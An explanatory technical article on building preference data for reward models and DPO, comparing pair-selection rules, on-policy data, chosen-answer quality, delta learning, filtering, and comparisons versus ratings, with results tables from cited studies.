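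The number of examples a budget buys is an imperfect measure of their value. In the Skywork project, adding 12 million preference pairs without quality control to a small curated set produced almost no gain. Raghavendra and colleagues also assume that the prompts are already available and cost nothing. That is reasonable when answers come from people and cost a dollar each, but if they come from a model and cost a tenth of a cent, good new prompts may well be scarcer than answers, and a team will feel more pressure to reuse the prompts it has.

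## Choosing which answers to compare

A team needs at least two answers to each preference prompt. These can come from the model in training, other models or people. If there are more than two, the team must also decide which ones to pair. Both the reward-model loss and the DPO loss depend only on the difference between the two answers in a pair, so any quality that both answers share, good or bad, does not affect the loss.

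### What one pair teaches

Suppose that a user asks whether it is safe to freeze cooked rice, and a judge rates four answers from 1 to 5.

| Answer | Content | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes: cool it quickly, freeze it, and reheat it until steaming | 4.5 |
| B | Yes: cool it quickly and freeze it | 4.0 |
| C | Yes: leave it on the counter overnight, then freeze it | 2.5 |
| D | Advice on storing uncooked rice | 1.0 |

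Three common selection rules turn these ratings into different training data:

| Rule | Pairs | Average rating of the chosen answer | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best against worst | A over D | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Best against random | A over B, C or D | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| All pairs | A over B, C and D; B over C and D; C over D | 4.0 | 2.0 |

Pairing the best answer with the worst teaches the model to answer the user's question, but doesn't address the dangerous advice in C. Pairing the best answer with a random one pushes down C one time in three, but pushes down B, a good answer, just as often. With all pairs, C is chosen once and rejected twice. Every pair has the same weight at the first step of DPO, so the net pushes on A, B, C and D are +3, +1, −1 and −3, the same order as the judge's ranking.

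How much a model learns from a pair depends on what it already does. A model that never confuses cooked with uncooked rice learns little from A over D. The problem is worse for a reward model. If it is trained only on pairs like A over D, it can become very good at spotting irrelevant answers and still have no basis for scoring B above C. This does no harm while the policy is weak and often gives irrelevant answers. Once the policy has improved, all its answers look like A, B or C, and the reward model has no basis for scoring the differences that now matter.

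Pairing the best answer with the worst may work about as well as pairing it with a random one. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments by Khaki and colleagues (2024) in which the two methods performed similarly on several tasks.

### On-policy, off-policy and mixed answers

On-policy answers contain the mistakes that the model in training makes, so judgements of them can correct those mistakes. But these answers go out of date. After a round of training, the policy writes different answers, and a reward model fitted to the old ones has to extrapolate to the new ones. When Meta trained Llama 2 in 2023, it therefore collected human preferences in weekly batches and used the newest version of the chat model to write the answers.

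Off-policy answers cost less because a team can reuse them for successive models. They can also be better than anything the current model would write. But they may differ from the model's own answers in style and content, in which case the comparisons contain little information about its typical errors.

Many teams use answers from both the model being trained and other models. Lambert and colleagues did this for Tülu 3, and found that DPO gave better results when the preference data included answers from their own SFT model than when it only had answers from other models. Even so, only about one in six of the pairs on reused SFT prompts contained an answer from the SFT model.

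Answers from an older version of the policy or from another model are a bigger problem for DPO than for PPO. PPO trains on fresh answers from the policy, so it can reinforce a good kind of answer that was missing from the preference pairs, provided the reward model scores it highly. DPO trains only on the answers already in the dataset. Pan and colleagues cite a comparison by Xu and colleagues (2024) in which a mismatch between the data and the model hurt DPO more than PPO.

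An important limit of DPO is that it has no term that directly makes excellent answers more likely if the preference pairs contain none. Pan and colleagues also offer a stronger claim as a theorem, that a step of DPO leaves the probability of an answer unchanged if the answer could never occur in the preference data. Taken literally, this is too strong, because all answers share the network's parameters and their probabilities must add up to 1, so changing some probabilities changes others.

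To test the effect of mixing in on-policy data, Pan and colleagues trained Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter SFT model on UltraFeedback prompts, using the model's own answers as the rejected ones in 0%, 10% or 20% of the data. With good chosen answers, 10% on-policy data raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score from 34.5 to 39.4 and GSM8K accuracy from 80.8% to 82.2%, while TruthfulQA fell by about two points. Going to 20% brought no further gain. With poor chosen answers, 10% raised the AlpacaEval 2 score only from 25.8 to 27.7, so on-policy answers did not make up for poor chosen ones.

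What happens if all the rejected answers come from the current policy, while the chosen answers stay fixed? Pan and colleagues show that DPO then turns into something close to SFT. The reason is a standard identity:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]=\sum_y\nabla\pi(y\mid x)=\nabla 1=0.$$

Here $\nabla$ is the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. DPO pushes down the log-probability of each rejected answer, but if those answers are samples from the policy itself, the pushes cancel on average. When $\beta$ is small, all pairs have nearly the same weight, so the weighting does not prevent this cancellation. This leaves the upward push on the chosen answers, which is SFT, and a weak KL penalty. In their experiments, this online DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2, and plain SFT on the chosen answers scored 35.8. On four other benchmarks, the two were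 within a point of each other.

The result does not apply when preference data is collected as it was for Llama 2, where the policy writes both answers and the judge picks the better one. The rejected answer is then the worse of two samples rather than a typical sample, so the pushes no longer cancel.

### The quality of the chosen answer

A common belief is that a wide gap in quality between the chosen and rejected answers makes for good preference data. Pan and colleagues argue that the quality of the chosen answer matters much more. They used a separate reward model to grade five answers to each prompt as best, high, medium, low or worst, and then trained Tülu 3's SFT model with DPO on different combinations. These are the results with about 41,600 UltraFeedback prompts:

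| Chosen / rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | Mean of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 12.7 | 54.5 |
| Low / worst | 25.8 | 59.8 |
| Medium / worst | 26.7 | 60.2 |
| High / worst | 30.9 | 62.5 |
| Best / worst | 36.5 | 64.3 |
| Best / low | 34.5 | 62.8 |
| Best / medium | 34.2 | 62.8 |
| Best / high | 33.6 | 62.0 |

The right-hand column is a simple average of the scores on AlpacaEval 2, MMLU, IFEval, TruthfulQA and GSM8K. On AlpacaEval 2, improving the chosen answer from low to best added 10.7 points when the rejected answer was always the worst one, while making the rejected answer worse added at most 2.9 points when the chosen answer was always the best one.

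A better chosen answer also widens the gap between the chosen and rejected answers, so this comparison alone cannot separate the two effects. Pan and colleagues therefore built more datasets that varied one and held the other fixed. With the gap held at about 3.5 points on the reward model's scale, better chosen answers raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 24.3 to 33.0. When they kept the chosen answers the same and narrowed the gap from 3.5 to 1.9, the score fell by only 1.4.

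The evidence is strong for AlpacaEval 2 but less clear elsewhere. Replacing low-quality chosen answers with the best ones raised the mean score across all five benchmarks by 4.4 points, while replacing high-quality rejected answers with the worst ones raised it by 2.3. On the smaller dataset, Open Assistant 2, the quality of the rejected answers made no consistent difference.

### Learning from two weak answers

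Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) seem to have found the opposite. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, they propose that the difference in quality between two answers (the delta) can be enough to improve a model, even when both answers are worse than what the model already writes, and even when SFT on the chosen answer would make the model worse.

They first tested this by counting bold section headings. Llama 3.2 3B wrote an average of 5.9 per answer. SFT on answers with three headings lowered this to 4.4, as expected. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned almost every word into a heading. When both answers had three headings, the number hardly changed (6.1), and when the preference was reversed, it dropped to 1.1. The pairs favored more headings but set no limit. This is both the appeal and the danger of delta learning, since the model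 can take a habit far beyond anything in the data.

Geng and colleagues then applied the idea to general post-training. They kept Tülu 3's SFT model and preference prompts but replaced the answers. A small model wrote all the chosen answers and an even smaller one from the same family wrote all the rejected ones, with no judge involved.

| Preference data | Average of the model that wrote the chosen answers | Tülu 3 8B after DPO |
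|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | – | 63.0 |

The scores are averages over 11 benchmarks. The best of the weak datasets matched the original data, which used answers from models with up to 72 billion parameters and about $10,000 worth of ratings from GPT-4o. Model size was a fairly good substitute for a judge. GPT-4o's labels matched the ranking by size on 80.5% of the pairs, and training on those labels instead gave a similar average (62.9).

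Geng and colleagues paired seven Qwen 2.5 models in all 21 possible ways and had GPT-4o rate samples of their answers from 1 to 5. The results after DPO improved as the average gap in ratings between the paired models grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Better chosen answers helped when the chosen answers were much weaker than those of the model being trained, but added little once they had reached its level.

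Two of the 21 datasets made the model worse than before DPO. In both, the 72-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen answers, and a model with 32 or 14 billion parameters wrote the rejected ones. The probability of both answers fell during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that this drop is especially harmful when both answers are much better than the model's own, because DPO is then suppressing good behaviour.

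To explain why weak answers can help, they analyse a simple classifier, the student, which learns to prefer the labels of one teacher to those of a weaker teacher. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ measure how closely the student, the better teacher and the weaker teacher agree with the truth, where 1 is perfect agreement. In high dimensions, and with suitable training settings, the student improves with high probability if

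$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)\;-\;\alpha_0\, s \;>\; 0,$$

where $s$ is the overlap between the student's errors and the difference between the teachers' errors. Suppose the student is at 0.8 and the teachers are at 0.6 and 0.4. The useful term is $0.2\times0.36=0.072$, so the student improves as long as $s$ is below 0.09, although both teachers are worse than it is. In high dimensions unrelated errors hardly overlap, and $s$ is usually close to zero. The condition can fail if the better teacher shares more of the student's particular mistakes than the weaker one does. The analysis also predicts that training for too long will do harm, as the student starts to learn the teachers' errors.

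### Whether the findings conflict

Both teams trained the same SFT model with DPO, so the difference must lie in the data or the tests. A formula that Pan and colleagues derive helps to explain it. If the chosen answers come from a distribution $\pi_w$ and the rejected answers come independently from $\pi_l$, the policy that minimises the DPO loss satisfies

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

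Pan and colleagues take this as evidence that the chosen answers are important. If the reference model wrote the rejected answers and $\beta=1$, the right-hand side reduces to $\pi_w$, so the trained model can only match the chosen answers. In general, though, the formula depends on the ratio of the chosen distribution to the rejected one, as delta learning requires. Suppose 60% of the chosen answers and 40% of the rejected ones are correct, and the reference model is already correct 80% of the time. With $\beta=1$, the weights for correct and incorrect answers are $0.8\times1.5=1.2$ and $0.2\times0.67\approx0.13$, so the optimal policy is correct 90% of the time, more often than either set of answers. The shift would be much larger with the smaller values of $\beta$ common in practice.

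The quality of the chosen answers therefore doesn't always limit how good the trained model can become, although Pan and colleagues describe it as a ceiling. Geng and colleagues raised the GSM8K score of Tülu 3's SFT model from 76.0% to 81.5% with DPO on pairs whose chosen answers came from Llama 3.2 3B, which itself scores 75.7%.

The two studies agree on several points. On UltraFeedback, even the low/worst pairs of Pan and colleagues improved the SFT model considerably, although on Open Assistant 2 such pairs lowered its IFEval score from 74.3 to 66.5. Both studies found that the gap between chosen and rejected answers stops mattering much once it is wide enough, and that poor chosen answers limit the gains. They disagree about whether the gains keep growing as the chosen answers improve beyond the model's own. The difference in benchmarks may explain much of this disagreement. Pan and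 colleagues saw the largest effects on AlpacaEval 2, which scores answers by their overall appeal to an AI judge, while Geng and colleagues averaged over 11 benchmarks, most of which test knowledge, reasoning or code. AlpacaEval 2 scores also varied the most in the experiments by Geng and colleagues, from 15.8 to 36.1 across the three weak datasets.

This suggests that a team with a limited budget would do well to pair chosen answers that are about as good as the model's own or better with rejected answers that are clearly worse. Paying for the best possible chosen answers makes most sense when the goal is a more appealing chat style.

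### Olmo 3's preference data

*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a later family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes how the developers used delta learning. The family's Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. Tülu 3's method, in which a judge compares answers from many models, did not suit them well because few models published their reasoning. The team instead had Qwen3 32B write all the chosen answers and Qwen3 0.6B all the rejected ones, for a pool of 200,000 prompts. They filtered the chosen answers but not the rejected ones, on the grounds that a wrong rejected answer can still provide a useful contrast.

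They tested the data on a 7-billion-parameter model in development, using ten benchmarks:

| Model | Average |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B (chosen answers) | 83.2 |
| Qwen3 0.6B (rejected answers) | 35.1 |
| Olmo 3 7B after SFT | 70.3 |
| The same, with further SFT on the chosen answers | 64.5 |
| The same, with DPO on the pairs | 72.9 |

Further SFT lowered every score. DPO on the same chosen answers raised accuracy on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, from 58.8% to 66.3%, but lowered the IFEval score from 79.7 to 75.2. In a separate comparison on the 7B model, with one run each, reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers reached an average of 74.1 when it followed DPO and 71.9 when it directly followed SFT. Dataset size also needed care, because the team found that stopping DPO early was important.

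The results show that the rejected answers can carry information that SFT on the chosen ones lacks. This fits the cancellation argument above, because the rejected answers came from a fixed, much weaker model, so the pushes against them did not cancel. But the Olmo 3 experiment does not test learning from two weak answers. Qwen3 32B is far stronger than the model in training, so Pan and colleagues could equally well cite the data as an example of good chosen answers. *Olmo 3* conjectures that SFT failed because the chosen answers were still weaker than the demonstrations the model had already seen. For the Instruct models, which answer without long reasoning, the team combined delta-learning pairs with pairs labelled by an AI judge and found that the gains complemented each other.

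Whether preference pairs improve a model also depends on the training set-up, so a poor result may not mean the data is bad. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes DPO with Olmo 3's preference data on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. With the usual settings, the model scored lower after DPO than after SFT, though the same recipe caused no such drop in a dense model. After the team switched off the mechanisms that spread work evenly over the sub-networks, DPO improved helpfulness and preserved reasoning.

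### Filtering pairs

A team can also improve existing data by discarding pairs. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) compared five public datasets: Tülu 3's preference data (TuluDPO), UltraFeedback, HelpSteer, Code-Preference-Pairs and a general mixture called ORPO. They scored all the answers with an independent reward model. In every dataset except the one for code, the chosen answer scored higher than the rejected one in only 70–80% of pairs.

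Removing the other pairs raised the average score over 14 benchmarks by 0.5 to 1.5 points for all five datasets and both models tested this way. This does not prove that the removed pairs had wrong labels. The reward model also makes mistakes, and many of the pairs may have been near ties, in which case removing them also widened the average gap between the better and worse answers.

Djuhera and colleagues then pooled the five datasets to build a new one, UltraMix. They kept a pair if an AI judge rated its prompt good or excellent and harder than very easy, if the reward model agreed with the preference, and if the chosen answer scored above a threshold. They also removed duplicate prompts. This left 170,000 pairs. Because the filters had removed many examples of some skills, they put back 17,000 pairs for mathematics and code and 3,000 for information-seeking and reasoning, though these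 3,000 had slightly weaker prompts.

| Preference data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| TuluDPO, only pairs the reward model agrees with | 54.9 | 60.5 |
| Pooled data, only pairs the reward model agrees with | 51.7 | 57.8 |
| Pooled data, filtered only by prompt quality | 53.3 | 58.2 |
| UltraMix recipe without the reward-model filter | 52.9 | 58.8 |
| UltraMix, 170,000 pairs | 54.2 | 60.5 |
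| UltraMix, 190,000 pairs | 56.0 | 62.1 |

The full UltraMix is 30% smaller than TuluDPO and beat it on average for all eight models that Djuhera and colleagues trained. They conclude that the filters work only in combination, which is true on the pooled data, where no single filter reached the level of TuluDPO. But the simplest filter, applied to TuluDPO alone, did as well as the 170,000-pair version of UltraMix for Qwen and better for Llama. Pooling changes the balance of tasks and brings in pairs from weaker datasets, and a filter that only checks the order of two answers cannot correct either problem. The loss was largest in mathematics, where Llama's accuracy on GSM8K was 80.7% after training on the filtered TuluDPO and 75.0% after training on the filtered pool.

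The effect of the last 3,000 pairs is harder to interpret. They make up less than 2% of UltraMix, yet the average rose by 0.7 points for Llama and 0.4 for Qwen when they were added, with gains on mathematics and code as well as instruction following. Some of that increase could be chance. Since 81% of UltraMix comes from TuluDPO, a team that already has one good dataset can probably get much of the benefit by cleaning it, which requires scoring each answer once.

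## Asking for comparisons, rankings or scores

Once a team has answers to each prompt, it can ask judges to pick the better of two, rank several, say how much better one is than another, or score each one. According to Lambert, teams usually train on the relative judgements and keep any scores as extra information about the data. A detail can affect the model only if the judges provide it and the loss uses it.

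| Form | Example | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary choice | A is better than B | The order of two answers | The size of the gap, and whether either answer is good |
| Ranking | A, then C, then B | The order of several answers | The sizes of the gaps |
| Graded choice | A is much better than B | The order and the rough size of the gap | Whether either answer is good |
| Score | A gets 4, B gets 4 | The level of each answer | Differences smaller than one step of the scale |
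| Per-aspect scores | A gets 5 for helpfulness and 2 for truthfulness | Strengths and weaknesses | How the judge would weigh them against each other |

### From one choice to a ranking

A binary choice is quick to make and fits directly into the reward-model loss or the DPO loss. A ranking gives more comparisons per answer read. A judge who ranks $K$ answers orders $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, which is 6 pairs for four answers and 36 for nine. InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine answers at a time.

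As with the recombined pairs in the Tülu 3 experiment, many of these pairs follow from others. Nine answers have $9! = 362{,}880$ possible orders, so a ranking of them carries at most $\log_2 362{,}880 \approx 18.5$ bits, whereas 36 independent choices could carry 36. Ouyang and colleagues found that when they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Each of nine answers appears in eight pairs, so the model was in effect training on the same text again and again. They therefore kept all the pairs from one prompt together in a batch and averaged their losses:

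$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{K(K-1)/2}\sum_{(y_w,\,y_l)}\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right].$$

The sum covers every pair in the ranking. Dividing it by the number of pairs prevents a prompt with nine answers from counting six times as much as a prompt with four.

A team can also train on the ranking without splitting it into pairs. Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, treat it as a series of choices. Under the multinomial logit model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two options, the probability that a judge picks $y_w$ as the best answer in a set $S$ is

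$$P(y_w \mid S, x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{\sum_{y\in S} e^{r(x,y)}}.$$

The probability of a full ranking is the probability of picking the top answer from the whole set, times the probability of picking the next from those left, and so on. If three answers have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the judge picks the best one first with probability 0.67 and then the second best with probability 0.73, so the full ranking has a probability of about 0.49. Replacing the rewards with DPO's log-ratios gives a loss that trains the policy directly. The same formula also works when judges name only the best of several answers.

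Tang and Feng trained three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and report consistent gains over competing methods on AlpacaEval 2 and on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user prompts. The extra information in rankings may not explain all of the gain, because one of their losses, based on a model that uses only the order of the answers, also did well on ordinary pairs.

Judging answers in groups may also save time. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), expert users trained simulated robots with two interfaces, spending 21 minutes on each. Policies trained with an interactive interface for comparing groups of behaviours received an average reward of 1,043, against 648 for those trained with an interface that showed pairs. The groupwise interface led to the better policy in seven of ten sessions. However, a simpler groupwise method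 without the interactive features showed no statistically significant advantage over pairs, so much of the gain may come from those features. The saving could also be smaller for language models, because people can take in a robot's movements at a glance but have to read long answers one by one.

### Recording how much better an answer is

A judge who has compared two answers can usually say how much better one is with little extra effort. Lambert gives a five-point scale that runs from A being much better, through a tie, to B being much better. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its Llama 2 models, describes four steps: significantly better, better, slightly better, and negligibly better or unsure. Meta's reward models ordered the "significantly better" pairs most accurately and were less accurate the closer the answers were in quality.

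Meta put the strength into the reward-model loss as a margin $m$, which is larger for stronger preferences:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = -\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)-m\big).$$

With $m=3$, the loss treats a 3-point gap between the reward model's scores as if the scores were equal, so the model has to separate the answers by clearly more than 3 points. The margin can also come from scores in the preference data. *UltraFeedback* (2023), which introduced the dataset of that name, sets the margin to the difference between the two answers' scores, scaled to at most 1, and uses zero for datasets that record only which answer was preferred.

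Another option is to use the strength as a weight. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, propose the scaled loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{scaled}} = -\,m\,\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big),$$

with $m$ equal to 1, 2 or 3 for "slightly better", "better" and "much better". A label of "much better" then has the same effect as including the pair three times. The table shows how hard each loss pushes the two scores apart, measured by its gradient with respect to the gap.

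| Current gap (chosen minus rejected) | Judge's label | Ordinary loss | Margin loss | Scaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | slightly better | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 1 | much better | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| −3 | slightly better | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| −3 | much better | 0.95 | 1.00 | 2.86 |

The margin mainly affects pairs that the reward model already orders correctly, because it requires a wider gap between their scores. When the model is badly wrong about a pair, the push to correct it is close to 1 whatever the label. With the scaled loss, that push is about three times as large if the pair has a "much better" label. Wang and colleagues add that scaling the loss should make training less sensitive to labelling errors, because judges make more mistakes on slight preferences than on strong ones.

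They tested all three losses on Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. On RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score, the ordinary and margin losses both reached 91.5 and the scaled loss reached 92.7. They then trained policies with the DPO version of each loss:

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.22 | 38.1 | 55.7 |
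| Ordinary DPO | 8.66 | 40.4 | 52.8 |
| DPO with a margin | 8.58 | 41.1 | 52.6 |
| Scaled DPO | 8.74 | 41.0 | 52.9 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that scaled DPO works best and that modelling the strength of preferences is important. The policy results hardly support this. The standard error on AlpacaEval 2 is about 1.7 points and the 95% confidence interval on Arena-Hard is about 3 points either way, so neither benchmark distinguishes the three methods. The remaining benchmark is MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 scores answers to 80 two-part questions from 1 to 10. The team had also used it to select model checkpoints.

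Another weakness of a scale such as "slightly better" to "much better" is that judges apply it to one prompt at a time. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) describes a choice between two models. One corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100 units to the developer. The other improves the style of two other answers, and each improvement is worth 0.2 units. A count of wins favors the second model, two prompts to one. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm that receives only binary comparisons can always find the model the developer would most prefer. The Bradley-Terry model infers the size of a gap from how often judges choose each answer, but judges might choose the corrected answer nearly every time, whether the error is a spelling mistake or a dangerous dose.

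Such trade-offs occur in practice. When Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out examples through a DPO run, 27% of them had a higher loss than at the start, even though the overall loss fell. They therefore asked five annotators how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one, and collected more than 25,000 such judgements. The reward model learns to match the stated amount $w$ by minimising

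$$\big(r(x,y')-r(x,y)-w\big)^2,$$

where $y'$ is the better answer. To make the annotators comparable, the team divided each person's amounts by their standard deviation. The annotators reported that naming an amount added roughly 6–10% to the time per example.

Whitfill and Slocum report that training on the amounts led to higher scores on benchmarks such as Arena-Hard than training on binary choices. It also reduced the squared error in predicting the amounts for held-out pairs by 56%, but this is weaker evidence because only the method trained on amounts had seen the scale used in the test. The annotators also didn't have to pay anything, and what five people say they would pay may not reflect the harm that a bad answer could do to a user.

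### Handling ties

Some answers are equally good, but the ordinary loss cannot represent a tie. One option is to forbid ties, as Wang and colleagues did to make annotators look harder for small differences. They then excluded the 22% of pairs for which the annotators' average score rounded to zero. Another option is to allow ties and discard them before training, as Ivison and colleagues did with votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models.

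Discarding ties removes useful evidence. If a judge considers a long answer and a short one equally good, the extra length added no value in that case. A reward model trained only on pairs with a winner gets no such examples, so it may overestimate the value of length.

A team can keep ties by averaging the loss over both possible orders, a method that *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) traces to Nakano and colleagues:

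$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac12\log\sigma(\Delta)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-\Delta),\qquad \Delta=r_\phi(x,y_1)-r_\phi(x,y_2).$$

This loss is lowest, at about 0.69, when the two scores are equal. When they differ by 2, it rises to about 1.13, and the gradient pulls the scores back together.

Other methods treat a tie as a third outcome. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes versions of DPO that use the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models, two older extensions of Bradley-Terry. In the Rao-Kupper model, the probability that $y_1$ wins is

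$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+\nu e^{r_2}},\qquad \nu\ge 1,$$

and whatever remains after adding the two winning probabilities is the probability of a tie. With equal rewards and $\nu=2$, each answer wins a third of the time and the judge declares a tie in the remaining third. Setting $\nu=1$ rules out ties and gives back Bradley-Terry.

### Scoring each answer on its own

A judge can also score an answer without seeing any alternative. The reward model then learns to predict the score $s$ by regression:

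$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{score}}=\mathbb{E}\big[(r_\phi(x,y)-s)^2\big].$$

A regression model's outputs keep the meaning of the original scale, so a team can discard every answer below a fixed level. A team can't do this with a model trained on comparisons. Wang and colleagues report that their regression models' outputs typically stayed within the 0-to-4 range of the training scores, whereas their best Bradley-Terry model gave scores between −33.5 and 2.7. Those scores only have meaning relative to other answers to the same prompt.

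Scores are coarse, however. Suppose someone asks for a packing list for a winter hike and gets two complete lists, A and B. A judge who reads them separately gives each one 4 out of 5, but when the same judge sees them side by side, they prefer B because it puts the safety equipment first. In regression, both lists have the same target, so once the reward model predicts 4 for each, the loss is zero and training does not raise B above A. If the team converts the scores into preference pairs, this pair is a tie and they probably discard it. A direct comparison records the preference for B. The usual pairwise loss is 0.69 when the rewards are equal, and training raises B's reward relative to A's. If seven in ten judges choose B, the loss is lowest when B's reward exceeds A's by $\ln(0.7/0.3)\approx0.85$.

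HelpSteer2-Preference shows that annotators often prefer one of two answers even when they score both as equally helpful. Its annotators saw two answers to a prompt, scored each from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other qualities, and then made a graded choice between them. At least three annotators judged most pairs, and the team averaged the three most similar judgements. The difference in helpfulness scores correlated strongly with the graded choice (0.90), but annotators still consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores.

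The two forms were about equally useful for training a reward model. Regression on helpfulness scores reached 93.0 on RewardBench, and the scaled loss on graded choices reached 92.7. A model trained first on the scores and then on the graded choices reached 93.7. When pairs derived from the scores replaced the graded choices, the result was 92.9. The graded choices therefore seem to have added information that the scores lacked, although the differences are small.

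### When ratings and comparisons disagree

Ratings and comparisons can also contradict each other. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both for answers by Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model. GPT-3.5 rated about 24,600 answers from 1 to 7 and compared about 46,500 pairs. It judged every pair in both orders, and the team recorded a tie if its choice changed. Crowdworkers judged a sample of 500 pairs, with different people giving the ratings and the comparisons. The table shows the percentage of these pairs in each category after combining three people's judgements.

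| | Comparison: equal | Comparison: answer 1 better | Comparison: answer 2 better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings equal | 13.3 | 12.4 | 15.1 |
| Answer 1 rated higher | 8.2 | 13.1 | 7.8 |
| Answer 2 rated higher | 9.3 | 6.4 | 14.2 |

Ratings and comparisons gave the same result for only 40.6% of the pairs that humans judged and 42% of those that GPT-3.5 judged. Unrelated judgements with the same totals for each outcome would have matched by chance about 33% and 38% of the time, respectively.

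Most of the mismatches were mild. In 45% of the human-judged pairs, one form gave a tie and the other a winner, while only 14.2% had opposite winners. People also disagree when they use the same form. Bansal and colleagues measured how well one person's comparisons matched the majority of three others, giving half credit when only one side declared a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. By the same rule, the two forms in the table agree 63.1% of the time. The similarity suggests that much of the human disagreement is ordinary noise, although 63.1% is still poor because each side of the table combines three people's judgements and should be less noisy than one person's. Differences between people cannot explain the 58% mismatch for GPT-3.5, which gave both kinds of judgement. In a smaller test, GPT-4 was inconsistent about half the time.

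Annotators' written explanations suggest that the form of feedback can change what they look for. One prompt asked for a fill-in-the-blank question that met a long list of conditions. Annotators who rated one answer at a time checked the conditions, and gave answer 1 scores of 4, 4 and 5 and answer 2 scores of 2, 1 and 2. Two of the three annotators who compared the answers preferred answer 2, one of them because it turned the task into a riddle while answer 1 was boring. Seeing the answers together seems to have an effect of its own. When annotators scored both answers side by side, the resulting order still disagreed with the separate ratings for 58% of pairs.

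To find out whether this affects the finished model, Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons. Alpaca-7B generated 64 answers to each of 553 new prompts, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. People then judged the selected answers against those of an older OpenAI model, either by comparing or by rating. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to Alpaca-7B's win rate.

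| Reward model trained on | Gain when people compare | Gain when people rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| Comparisons | 11.2 | 4.3 |

Comparisons look far better than ratings when the test also uses comparisons, but slightly worse when it uses ratings. The difference in training loss does not explain this. When researchers repeated the experiment with smaller reward models, they converted the ratings into pairs and used the same loss for both types of feedback, yet each type still did better when the test used that type.

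Picking the best of 64 answers doesn't change the policy, so the team also fine-tuned Alpaca-7B on the selected answers to 5,000 prompts. With GPT-3.5 as the evaluator, the model based on comparisons won 43.3% of the time in a test by comparison, against 42.0% for the model based on ratings. In a test by rating, the comparison-based model won 43.0% of the time and the rating-based model 44.0%. As with best-of-64 selection, the model whose feedback matched the test did better. But with 553 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so the study leaves the effect on a trained policy uncertain.

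A larger effect appeared when Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 70B Instruct with DPO on their direct comparisons and, separately, on pairs derived from the helpfulness scores of the same dataset:

| Preference pairs | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| From direct comparisons | 8.66 | 40.4 | 52.8 |
| From helpfulness scores | 8.61 | 32.6 | 47.7 |

The pairs derived from scores left the model below its starting point of 38.1 on AlpacaEval 2. This is good evidence that a team planning to use DPO should ask for comparisons rather than convert old ratings. But the results also fit the pattern that Bansal and colleagues found. The advantage of direct comparisons is large on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, which compare two answers, and almost absent on MT-Bench, which scores answers one at a time. The two training sets also contain somewhat different pairs, because a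 pair can be a tie in one form and have a winner in the other.

Ratings can cost less to collect than comparisons. Five answers to a prompt need five ratings but ten pairwise comparisons, unless the judge ranks all five at once. Bansal and colleagues spent $150 on ratings from GPT-3.5 and $600 on comparisons. The comparisons cost more partly because the team requested each one twice.

Comparisons can also be used during reinforcement learning. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) replaces the usual reward model with one that compares the policy's new answer with a reference answer. On an in-house 70-billion-parameter model, this version of PPO outperformed the standard one, mainly in reasoning, instruction following and long texts. The experiment supports comparison as a training signal, but it does not show that people should give their judgements as comparisons, because it did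 not change what the judges were asked.

### Rating each quality separately

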